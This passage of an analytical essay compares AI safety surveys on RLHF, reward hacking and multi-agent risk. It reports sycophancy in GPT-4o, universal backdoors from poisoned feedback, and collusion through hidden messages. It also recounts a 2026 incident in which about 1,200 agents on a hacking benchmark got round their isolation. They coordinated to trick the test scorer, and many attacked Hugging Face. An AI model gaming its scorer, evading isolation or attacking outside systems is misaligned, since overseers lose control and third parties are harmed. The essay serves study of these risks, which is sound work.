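Appendix B of their paper gives a short reason for each label and calls five of the labels marginal. Two of the five problems are labelled tractable (careless mistakes and attacks on the trained model) and three fundamental (representing one person's values, reward models that generalise badly, and poor behaviour in deployment). The reasons don't separate the two groups well. Careless mistakes and bad generalisation will never disappear, but better working conditions would reduce the first and better sampling would reduce the second. Even so, careless mistakes count as tractable and bad generalisation as fundamental. Depending on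 how the five marginal problems are labelled, the number of fundamental problems ranges from 7 to 12.

The problem of a diverse society fits the rule only trivially, because according to Appendix B it is a limitation of AI alignment itself, not of RLHF. A single model that serves people with conflicting wishes will disappoint some of them, however its developers train it. The reason given for power-seeking, that power is useful to agents, has nothing to do with human feedback either. The "fundamental" label is therefore a good reason not to expect better RLHF to solve a problem, but not a reason to expect another method to solve it.

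### What a comparison leaves out

The RLHF paper's best argument for one of the problems it calls fundamental is an invented example in which a model can give two responses. Raters always see that response A is worth 1. Response B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise think it is worth 0. When they compare the two, they prefer A 60 percent of the time, but if they gave scores instead, A would average 1 and B would average 4.

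The equations show what happens next. Suppose that the reward model cannot tell which examples of B the raters will recognise. To match a preference of 60 percent, the Bradley-Terry model needs a reward gap of

$$\hat{r}(A) - \hat{r}(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41,$$

so the worse response gets the higher reward. The gap would be the same if B were worth 10,000, because a comparison records which response the rater preferred but not by how much.

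Training the policy then makes the error larger. A common form of the correction $C(y)$ penalises drift from the original model with strength $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of A against B by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the original model gives both responses equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives response A about 98 percent of the time, although raters preferred it in only 60 percent of comparisons.

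Casper and colleagues describe both parts of this effect in words, under separate headings: the majority wins when raters disagree, and reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied. Asking raters for scores would avoid the error in the example, but people find it harder to give a number than to pick a favourite, and different raters use the numbers differently.

The survey includes the matching questions but not the example. In question 94 Anwar and colleagues ask for better models of human preference than Bradley-Terry, and in question 135 they ask how ways of communicating values differ in the information they carry. Both are good questions, but the survey doesn't explain what is wrong with Bradley-Terry.

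### Numbers in one text, newer findings in the other

The RLHF paper is strongest on human raters. It cites three studies (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020; Ouyang and colleagues, 2022; Bai and colleagues, 2022) in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63 to 77 percent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so 63 percent is only 13 percentage points above chance.

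The 63% agreement rate is also ambiguous. If each rater independently picks the first option with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.63 when $p$ is about 0.75. This could mean that everyone wants the same thing but makes a mistake a quarter of the time, or equally that nobody makes mistakes and a quarter of the raters want something else. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques assume the first explanation and treat disagreement as noise. Asking the same people twice would help distinguish the two, because settled preferences mostly stay the same between occasions, while random mistakes change.

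The paper also cites OpenAI's report that roughly half of the raters in one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. For tasks that are too hard to judge, its main figure is the one already mentioned from Saunders and colleagues, who found that raters missed over half of the critical errors in summaries. On replacing human raters with AI models, the paper cites three studies in which people disagreed with the AI feedback up to 10 percent of the time (Perez and colleagues, 2022), 46 percent (Casper and colleagues, 2023, in a different paper) and 22 percent (Lee and colleagues, 2023). The experiments were too different for an average to be meaningful, and the disagreement rates don't show whether the people or the AI models were wrong.

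None of the survey passages listed above gives a numerical result about human feedback. The section on raters mentions bias, cost and the finding that many crowdworkers use LLMs to do their rating, but it does not report how often raters err or disagree.

Elsewhere, though, the survey reports more of what studies found. In 2023 Casper and colleagues thought it unclear whether a malicious rater could feasibly poison the feedback. Rando and Tramèr (2023) had tried it by the time of the survey, and Anwar and colleagues report that RLHF resisted poisoning considerably better than instruction tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns from example answers. But a successful attack on RLHF was worse, because it could plant a universal backdoor, a trigger that gives the attacker access to any harmful capability the model has. The survey also cites Kirk and colleagues (2023) for a trade-off,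 of which the RLHF paper covers only one side. Finetuning with reinforcement learning seems to generalise more robustly than finetuning on examples, but it can make responses less varied.

The RLHF paper reports how often AI judges disagree with people, and the survey reports that the judges' errors tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judges' own outputs.

### Specificity scores

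For each of seven survey sections, the table below scores the first question on that section's subject. It also scores the first tractable and first fundamental problem at each step in the RLHF paper, and the paper's first problem about training the reward model and policy together. As before, background text counts for both papers.

| Stated problem | Method | Measure | Result | Earlier work | Score |
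|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 74: human feedback in pretraining | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 77: what finetuning changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Survey, 79: benchmarks for generalisation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 81: learning from few adversarial examples | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 93: making human evaluation robust | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Survey, 96: formalising scalable oversight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
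| Survey, 127: training stage most open to poisoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Paper: choosing representative raters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper: tasks too hard to judge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper: evaluating reward models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper: representing one person's values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper: making reinforcement learning work well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper: poor behaviour in deployment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
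| Paper: shifts in the data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The survey averages 2.7 and the paper 2.4, and question 127 accounts for more than half of the difference. It is the first real problem in this comparison to score a 4. Anwar and colleagues name three training stages and suggest comparing how much poisoned data an attack needs at each, so the stage that needs the least is the answer. (They also ask what explains the differences, which is much more open.)

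As expected, the RLHF paper never gets the point for a result, but its descriptions of flaws sometimes contain a research question. In discussing the evaluation of reward models, for example, Casper and colleagues write that nobody knows which choices in training the policy most affect the evaluation's accuracy. A student could start on that question more easily than on question 93.

### Rewards from a program

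RLHF practice has changed since both texts came out. One large change is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer and no reward model is necessary. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code and see whether it passes its tests. For a task $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is simply

$$v(x, y) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

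According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), replacing the reward model was meant to prevent reward hacking and has had great success on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

RLVR returns to handwritten reward functions. Casper and colleagues count avoiding these among the advantages of RLHF, because models tend to exploit them. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different tasks. When a model solves an equation, matching the right answer is very close to what people want, but nobody can write a short program that recognises good advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible but concedes that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness. Casper and colleagues' proposals for improving RLHF include rewarding the steps of a mathematical solution, but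 not rewarding answers checked by a program.

RLVR also has a difficulty of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the subject from the viewpoint of statistics, explains that the hard part is no longer estimating what people want from noisy ratings. It is finding any correct answer to reward. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes 64 attempts, the chance of even one success is

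$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6\%,$$

and the other 94 percent of the time the checker gives it nothing to learn from. Sparse rewards and the need for exploration are exactly what the RLHF paper describes under its tractable problem of making reinforcement learning work well. The review also warns that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and it regards RLVR as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement.

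Reward hacking remains a problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) points out that training on code still depends on how well developers design the reward, and that a model can exploit a badly designed one.

### Feedback from AI models

Developers can have another LLM rate outputs on tasks that no program can check. This costs little and avoids rater fatigue. Casper and colleagues were cautious about it, because someone would first have to make sure that the AI giving the feedback was itself aligned.

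Later work supports their caution. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking as a risk with both reward models and LLM judges. It suggests that hacking often happens at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the model's behaviour makes a large difference to its score. In one training run with an LLM judge, the gradient (the steepness of the reward) grew as hacking set in, and the true reward collapsed. The paper proposes penalising steepness so that training avoids such peaks. This method outperformed the baselines in the paper's experiments with reward models, LLM judges and rule-based rewards. It would count as progress on a fundamental problem, although it makes hacking less likely without making the judge more accurate.

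### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

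The RLHF paper describes a very similar problem under the trade-off between cost and quality. Casper and colleagues warn that companies will save money by using free feedback from their products' users, and that this data can be biased. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to save money, so only the warning about bias came true.

The testing failed in a way the paper also describes. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers found the model "off", but that OpenAI went ahead after good results in A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions of a product. Casper and colleagues had pointed out that developers usually evaluate reward models by the same human approval they train on, so errors in training tend to reappear in the evaluation. Users who like flattery will reward it during training and again in an A/B test, while the testers who objected were using a different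 standard.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help, because people may tire of flattery. But a user whom the model has misled may stay satisfied for a long time.

The incident doesn't prove that RLHF causes sycophancy in general, which Casper and colleagues called unclear in 2023. There is now more evidence. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls earlier causal accounts incomplete, because it was often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible. Both were responsible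 in the example with responses A and B, where the comparisons produced a small gap in reward and the optimisation turned it into a large gap in behaviour.

### The 23 problems in 2026

These three changes affect the listed problems very unevenly. The table below places each problem by what seems to be the stronger effect on it, though some could go in two rows. "Untouched" means only that these changes had little effect on a problem.

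| By 2026 | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | Raters' harmful biases; evaluating reward models; making reinforcement learning work well | Raters who can be misled; cost against quality; reward hacking |
| Eased where a program can check answers | Choosing representative raters; raters who poison the data; careless mistakes; shifts in the data; overfitting to the reward model | Tasks too hard to judge; reward models that generalise badly |
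| Untouched | Raters who see only part of the situation; biased choice of examples; attacks on the trained model; biases from pretraining; loss of variety | Rich against efficient feedback; representing one person's values; representing a diverse society; poor behaviour in deployment; power-seeking |

Six problems are borne out, seven are eased and ten are untouched. Sycophancy is listed under raters' harmful biases because Casper and colleagues first discuss it there. Tasks too hard to judge are in the middle row because programs can check some answers that few people could, such as the solution to a difficult equation. Programs can't check a long policy recommendation, which is the kind of case scalable oversight is for.

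The fundamental labels have held up fairly well. The two fundamental problems in the middle row became easier because developers stopped using human ratings for some tasks. For such problems, Casper and colleagues recommend either avoiding RLHF or compensating with further safety measures. The tractable labels look weaker. Five tractable problems also became easier, but for the same reason, rather than because developers had found better ways to choose raters or prevent their mistakes. For conversation and advice, where developers still depend on people's judgement, those five problems are about as hard as they were in 2023.

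## Multi-agent risk in the survey and in its own report

Of the three subjects, only multi-agent risk has its own challenge among the survey's 18. It is covered in section 2.6, which has five subsections, a table and nine research questions (54 to 62). The rest of the matching material is mainly a few sentences in section 2.5.4 about agents that evade the systems monitoring them.

Section 2.6 is titled "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety", which is also its main claim. Anwar and colleagues base this claim on the standard game theory lesson that agents can leave everyone worse off when each pursues its own goal as well as possible, as in an arms race or the depletion of a common resource.

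An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that $n$ agents share a resource. Overusing it gives an agent a benefit $b$ and causes damage $c$, which all the agents share equally. Overuse pays for the individual but harms the group whenever

$$\frac{c}{n} < b < c.$$

Suppose ten agents share a resource, and each agent that overuses it gains 3 but causes damage of 10, split equally among all ten. An agent that overuses the resource bears only 1 of the damage it causes, so it ends up 2 better off than if it had held back, whatever the others do. If all ten overuse it, each ends up with $3 - 10 = -7$. None of them is misaligned, because each does exactly what its owner wants, and a developer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

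The problem disappears if a single owner runs all ten agents and tells them to maximise the total. But Anwar and colleagues also argue that some behaviour appears only in groups, so testing agents individually can't reveal it, and this applies even when there is a single owner. Both arguments show that testing each agent is not enough, but neither shows how often groups of safe agents fail.

### What the five subsections cover

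- Section 2.6.1 is about training. Developers give LLMs little practice with other agents, so an LLM's conduct in a group depends mostly on what it absorbed from human text. That could include altruism or spite, as well as skills such as negotiation.
- Section 2.6.2 is about *correlated failures*. Many agents run on similar or identical models, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. The same similarity might make it easier for them to cooperate.
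- Section 2.6.3 is about *emergent functionality*, meaning abilities that appear only when agents interact.
- Section 2.6.4 is about collusion, in which agents cooperate at other people's expense, possibly through messages that a human reader would not notice.
- Section 2.6.5 is about *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in this field have proposed many ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate, including payments between agents, contracts and reputations.

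Anwar and colleagues use a table to explain why those proposals may not work for LLM agents. A typical MARL agent is fairly small, has an explicit objective, and learns mainly by reinforcement, with little data from people. An LLM is very large, has only an implicit objective, and learns mainly by predicting human text. A promised payment will influence an agent built to maximise a number, but nobody can identify such a number in an LLM. LLMs also share many human biases, and classical MARL methods become impractical for models of their size.

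### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by whether the agents' goals are the same, partly different or completely opposed.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together on it, as with the two self-driving cars that block an ambulance.

*Conflict* happens between agents whose goals differ but still leave room for mutual gain. It covers every outcome off the *Pareto frontier*, where at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. The ten agents with −7 each are in conflict in this sense, even if none wishes another harm. The multi-agent report's examples include GovSim, a benchmark in which LLM agents share a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 LLMs on it, and even the best kept the resource from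 collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using algorithms to set prices. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that this raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the algorithms had learned to collude.

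Progress in AI should affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals lead them away from the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively. Section 2.6 of the survey doesn't compare the failures this way. Such a comparison would help a student choose a topic, since some research on miscoordination may solve a problem that would have faded anyway.

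### Seven things that make failure more likely

The *risk factors* are mechanisms that produce these failures. They overlap, and most can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

- *Information asymmetries* exist when some agents know things that others don't. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a trading agent to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled others about the state of the market.
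- *Network effects* depend on how agents are connected. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million LLM agents, in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent at each step, 20 steps would be enough, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million.
- *Selection pressures* determine which traits survive training and the later choices of developers and users. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let successful strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70 percent and declined, while those based on Gemini were often below 60 percent.
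- *Destabilising dynamics* are runaway or unpredictable effects among agents that keep adapting to each other. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking 24 million dollars for a biology textbook. To see how, imagine that one program always charges 1 percent less than its rival and the rival always charges 25 percent more. Each round then multiplies the price by about 1.24, and a 100-dollar book passes 24 million dollars after 59 rounds.
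- *Commitment and trust* matter because agents that can't make believable promises miss out on useful agreements. But agents that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. The Soviet Union built an automated system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated.
- *Emergent agency* means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A single termite can't build a mound, but a colony can.
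- *Multi-agent security* is about attacks that become possible when many agents interact. Jones and colleagues (2024) combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that has fewer restrictions. In one task, writing code with security flaws, single models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time and the combination succeeded 43 percent of the time.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues is good evidence for the survey's main claim, because a developer could have judged each model safe by itself. But a person divided the work, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have done so themselves.

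### Matching the survey to the scheme

| Subsection of the survey | Closest heading in the multi-agent report |
|---|---|
| 2.6.1, training | Selection pressures |
| 2.6.2, correlated failures | Network effects |
| 2.6.3, emergent functionality | Emergent agency, partly selection pressures |
| 2.6.4, collusion | Collusion |
| 2.6.5, MARL research | Conflict, commitment and trust |

Section 2.6.3 of Anwar and colleagues' survey falls under two of Hammond and colleagues' headings because the survey uses "emergent" more broadly. One of its examples is tool use that individual agents learned by interacting with others. Hammond and colleagues put such cases under "selection pressures" and use "emergent agency" only for what a group can do as a whole.

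The survey has no subsection for four of the ten headings: miscoordination, information asymmetries, destabilising dynamics and multi-agent security. Anwar and colleagues mention most of these in passing, for instance asymmetric information as a cause of market failure and feedback loops as a source of new behaviour.

Conflict is a less obvious gap in the survey. Section 2.6.5 lists ways to reduce it, but the survey describes the conflicts themselves in only a sentence or so. Hammond and colleagues give details, including a study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which LLM agents controlled eight imaginary nations. All five LLMs tested escalated in some way, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available.

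The report's most useful addition to the survey is on commitment. Anwar and colleagues list making and keeping credible commitments among the abilities worth testing, and in question 62 they ask how to adapt contracts and similar mechanisms so that LLM agents get the same benefits. Hammond and colleagues point out that the same ability helps extortionists. Victims of ransomware, for example, are more likely to pay if the attacker can guarantee to restore their data. A commitment that nobody can cancel is also dangerous when it rests on a mistake, such as a false alarm in a warning system. Someone working on question 62 from the survey alone could easily build a tool for making threats.

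The survey by Anwar and colleagues is better on MARL. Hammond and colleagues describe more of the methods and observe that nobody had really transferred them to LLM agents, but they have no equivalent of the survey's table of reasons to expect difficulty. The survey also cites a 2023 study by Yocum and colleagues as encouraging evidence that some of the mechanisms make LLM agents more cooperative. Although it is the earlier text, it therefore gives a somewhat more hopeful impression of how far this research had come.

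### An earlier list of open problems

Dafoe and colleagues had already written a paper about cooperation between agents, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They wanted AI researchers to work on cooperation directly, by building agents that can cooperate and tools that help people and machines do so. They proposed to organise part of this research around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitments and institutions.

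All four return in the multi-agent report, mostly as remedies. Understanding becomes research on modelling other agents, for example, and institutions become shared rules and reputation systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* starts from what agents need to cooperate, while Hammond and colleagues start from how groups of agents fail. They also present their discussion of collusion as something earlier agendas lacked. That seems a little unfair to the 2020 paper, which Anwar and colleagues cite for the point that cooperation can be undesirable.

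### Specificity scores

The table scores all nine of the survey's questions and the first research direction under each of the multi-agent report's ten headings.

| Stated problem | Method | Measure | Result | Earlier work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 54: how training shapes behaviour in groups | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 55: benchmarks for cooperation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 56: using similarity to improve cooperation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
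| Survey, 57: correlated failures | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 58: emergent functionality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Survey, 59: benchmarks for collusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 60: preventing and detecting collusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Survey, 61: training agents not to collude | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Survey, 62: adapting MARL methods | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Report, miscoordination: communication | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
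| Report, conflict: learning to give incentives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Report, collusion: detection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Report, information: information design | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Report, networks: evaluation and monitoring | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Report, selection: testing with varied partners | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Report, dynamics: understanding them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Report, commitment: keeping humans in the loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
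| Report, emergence: empirical exploration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Report, security: interaction protocols | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The survey averages 2.8 and the multi-agent report 2.4, which is again a small lead for the survey.

Question 55 would get its 3 points without any background. In it, Anwar and colleagues ask how to measure the success and failure of cooperation, list three studies with environments that researchers could use, and suggest making LLM versions of two existing tests, Melting Pot (a collection of multi-agent games) and Hanabi (a cooperative card game). Question 61 would score 0 by itself because its full text is "How can we train LLM-agents to avoid colluding behavior?" It gets 2 points from a sentence in section 2.6.5 that suggests adapting an existing training algorithm by Hu and colleagues (2021).

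Question 58 scores 4 because part of it can be answered clearly. Anwar and colleagues ask whether groups of LLM agents show emergent functionality. Their background passage describes one form of this, in which a group performs a task that no member could perform alone. One well-documented case would show that the answer is yes, though no experiment could prove that it is no. The survey already cites a candidate, a 2023 study by Juneja and colleagues. The question also asks which worrying abilities are most likely to emerge, which is much more open.

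The research direction on dynamics also comes close to a result. Hammond and colleagues ask whether the chaotic behaviour of idealised learning algorithms also occurs in real ones. But the real algorithms involve randomness, and they acknowledge in a footnote that chaos is rigorously defined only for systems without it.

Taking only the first direction under each heading misses the most precise question in the multi-agent report. Under the effects of training, Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents rewarded for outperforming others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded only for their own results. A researcher could test this by training both kinds and comparing them in the same shared-resource game. The question deserves a 4, and it is as narrow as Hammond and colleagues said they wanted their proposals to be. Many of their directions, however, are paragraphs that mention half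 a dozen possible projects without developing any.

### Evidence, including two new experiments

Hammond and colleagues include 13 case studies. Ten describe historical events or other researchers' work. The other three describe experiments the team ran itself because it found no suitable examples.

Section 2.6 of the survey has no numerical results. It cites the German petrol study in half a sentence, as one of two references for the claim that simple AI systems have colluded in the real world, and doesn't give the size of the effect. Both texts cite a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues on hidden messages between LLMs. Hammond and colleagues report success rates for several models, while Anwar and colleagues report in the survey that such collusion can arise even when developers have told the agents not to collude, which is arguably the more important finding for safety.

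The new driving experiment used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older LLM from OpenAI. The researchers finetuned one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can process images, described the scene in words, and each finetuned model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The two models had not interacted before. A run failed if their choices blocked the ambulance.

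The finetuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5 percent. Ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40, or 5 percent. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, but the finetuned models differed from the ordinary ones both in being specialised and in having incompatible rules. Pairing two models trained on American rules would have shown whether the incompatibility alone caused the failures. The researchers also largely built in the result by teaching one model to go right and the other to go left. The experiment shows that models don't automatically notice such a clash. Hammond and colleagues warn that real driving involves complex sensors and continuous control.

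In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions with answers for each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, for instance with humour or for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent at the start to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

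If each rewrite loses the same fraction of what is left, a fall from 96 to 60 percent means that each one preserves

$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.96}\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.94,$$

or about 94 percent. Someone who tested a single rewrite would see accuracy drop from 96 to about 91 percent and might find that acceptable. This makes the experiment a good illustration of why small errors matter more in a network.

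The case study's title refers to "falsities and bias", but the test can't distinguish a false statement from a missing one, such as a date left out of a funny version of an article. It is also debatable whether the experiment belongs in a report that excludes single-system risks, because GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting, and one copy working through eight drafts would presumably have lost about as much information.

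In the remaining experiment, an LLM finetuned on texts about manipulating LLMs sometimes tried to manipulate another LLM that was scoring its work. Anwar and colleagues seem to have already cited this finding in their section on single agents.

### The 1,200 agents at OpenAI

A much larger test of both texts happened by accident in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

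OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some of these agents noticed traces of others in a shared package repository. One agent started a message board there on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

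The agents soon organised themselves. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan. They spent most of their effort on finding a general way to trick the program that scored the tests. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thinks their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

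The exact numbers are less certain than the overall course of events. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they say those agents are often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity.

### Which stated problems describe it?

Question 58 is the best match in the survey. The agents organised themselves, and METR reports that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. This answers the first part of the question with a yes, and the evidence did not come from an experiment designed to test it.

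The survey's three questions on collusion (59 to 61) also apply. In question 60, Anwar and colleagues ask how to make sure that the often implicit rules of a situation withstand collusion among the agents in it. ExploitGym was such a situation, where the designers had planned for agents working alone and the agents found that they could do better together.

The other five questions are less relevant. Questions 55, 56 and 62 are about getting agents to cooperate more, and these agents were already cooperating. Shared training (questions 54 and 57) might explain why so many agents acted the same way, but the incident alone isn't enough evidence for this.

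The case fits four headings in the multi-agent report: collusion, network effects, multi-agent security and emergent agency. It counts as collusion because Hammond and colleagues define the term as unwanted cooperation, which includes cooperation between agents with compatible interests. It would be harder to classify under the older idea of collusion as rivals secretly fixing prices.

Network effects also influenced what the agents did. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the benchmark asked for, but they held off submitting them because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check. The founder of the message board passed the belief on to the later coordinator, and hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around the supposed check. The rewriting experiment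 was about facts getting lost as they pass through a network, whereas here an error persisted and shaped what the whole group did.

The case matters most for emergent agency, the only heading for which Hammond and colleagues had no case study. They wrote that they knew of no example among advanced AI agents, such as those based on LLMs. Eighteen months later, this case is a plausible example, at least for abilities. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. An agent working alone gains nothing from an experiment that ruins its only attempt, so only a group can learn this way. Hammond and colleagues don't count a simple sum of separate skills as emergence, but this ability is more than that.

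The evidence for an emergent goal is weaker. Each agent was trying to pass its own test, and a general cheat would have helped all of them, which is enough to explain most of the cooperation. The agents that took risks for the group seem harder to explain this way, though METR notes that some of them thought they had already seen evidence that would disqualify them, in which case they had little to lose.

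Anwar and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues pay a lot of attention to messages hidden inside innocent text, which a monitor might read without noticing anything. Both texts miss the kind of communication these agents used. The messages METR quotes are abbreviated but readable. The agents didn't need to disguise them because they were using a channel that OpenAI had not intended for communication.

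Neither text lists isolating agents from one another as an open problem. Anwar and colleagues suggest narrowing the channels between agents as a remedy for collusion, and Hammond and colleagues briefly mention that communication protocols could support isolation. Hammond and colleagues also discuss Drexler's (2022) argument that developers can easily prevent collusion, for example by restricting how agents communicate, but they object that hardly anyone had tested this. The July incident supports their objection. OpenAI had tried to cut off communication completely, but the agents got around the restriction using only the permissions they needed to install software.

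## How other field-wide surveys treat the three subjects

The 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues is only one attempt to cover all of AI safety, and it may not be typical. The three other texts measured below, one earlier and two later, mostly contain less about the three subjects.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, covered the field in about 13 pages, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They picked four problems they considered ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which concerns the wider setting in which people run AI systems.

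*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. It sets out technical research priorities that scientists, companies and governments could broadly agree on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated it after a second meeting in May 2026.

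The 2025 Singapore edition draws on 13 earlier agendas and reviews, including the 2024 survey and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Stephen Casper, an author of three of the papers already compared, helped coordinate the writing of that edition and was one of three lead writers of the 2026 edition. If the Singapore texts leave something out about RLHF or unlearning, someone involved probably knew about it.

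The word counts in the table are approximate and leave out references in brackets. They cover only text on the subject itself, not the whole matching passage. Counted this way, the 2024 survey has 205 words on unlearning. None of the three texts mentions RLHF by name, so the RLHF rows count text on rewards based on human approval and on conflicts between people's preferences. Each score is for the most specific research direction in the passage, on the same scale of 0 to 4. Scoring only that direction favours these texts over those scored earlier.

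| Survey and subject | Words | Best score | Main evidence | Main papers cited there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, unlearning | 83 | 1 | None | None |
| 2021, RLHF | 380 | 2 | A game-playing agent that exploited its score | None |
| 2021, multi-agent risk | 13 | 1 | None | None |
| 2025, unlearning | 50 | 2 | None | None, probably by mistake |
| 2025, RLHF | 510 | 2 | Chatbots that pander; a model that cheated on coding tests | RLHF paper |
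| 2025, multi-agent risk | 180 | 2 | None | Multi-agent report |
| 2026, unlearning | 210 | 3 | Unlearning undone within several hundred training steps | None |
| 2026, RLHF | 450 | 2 | As in 2025, plus harm to users | None |
| 2026, multi-agent risk | 425 | 2 | None | Multi-agent report |

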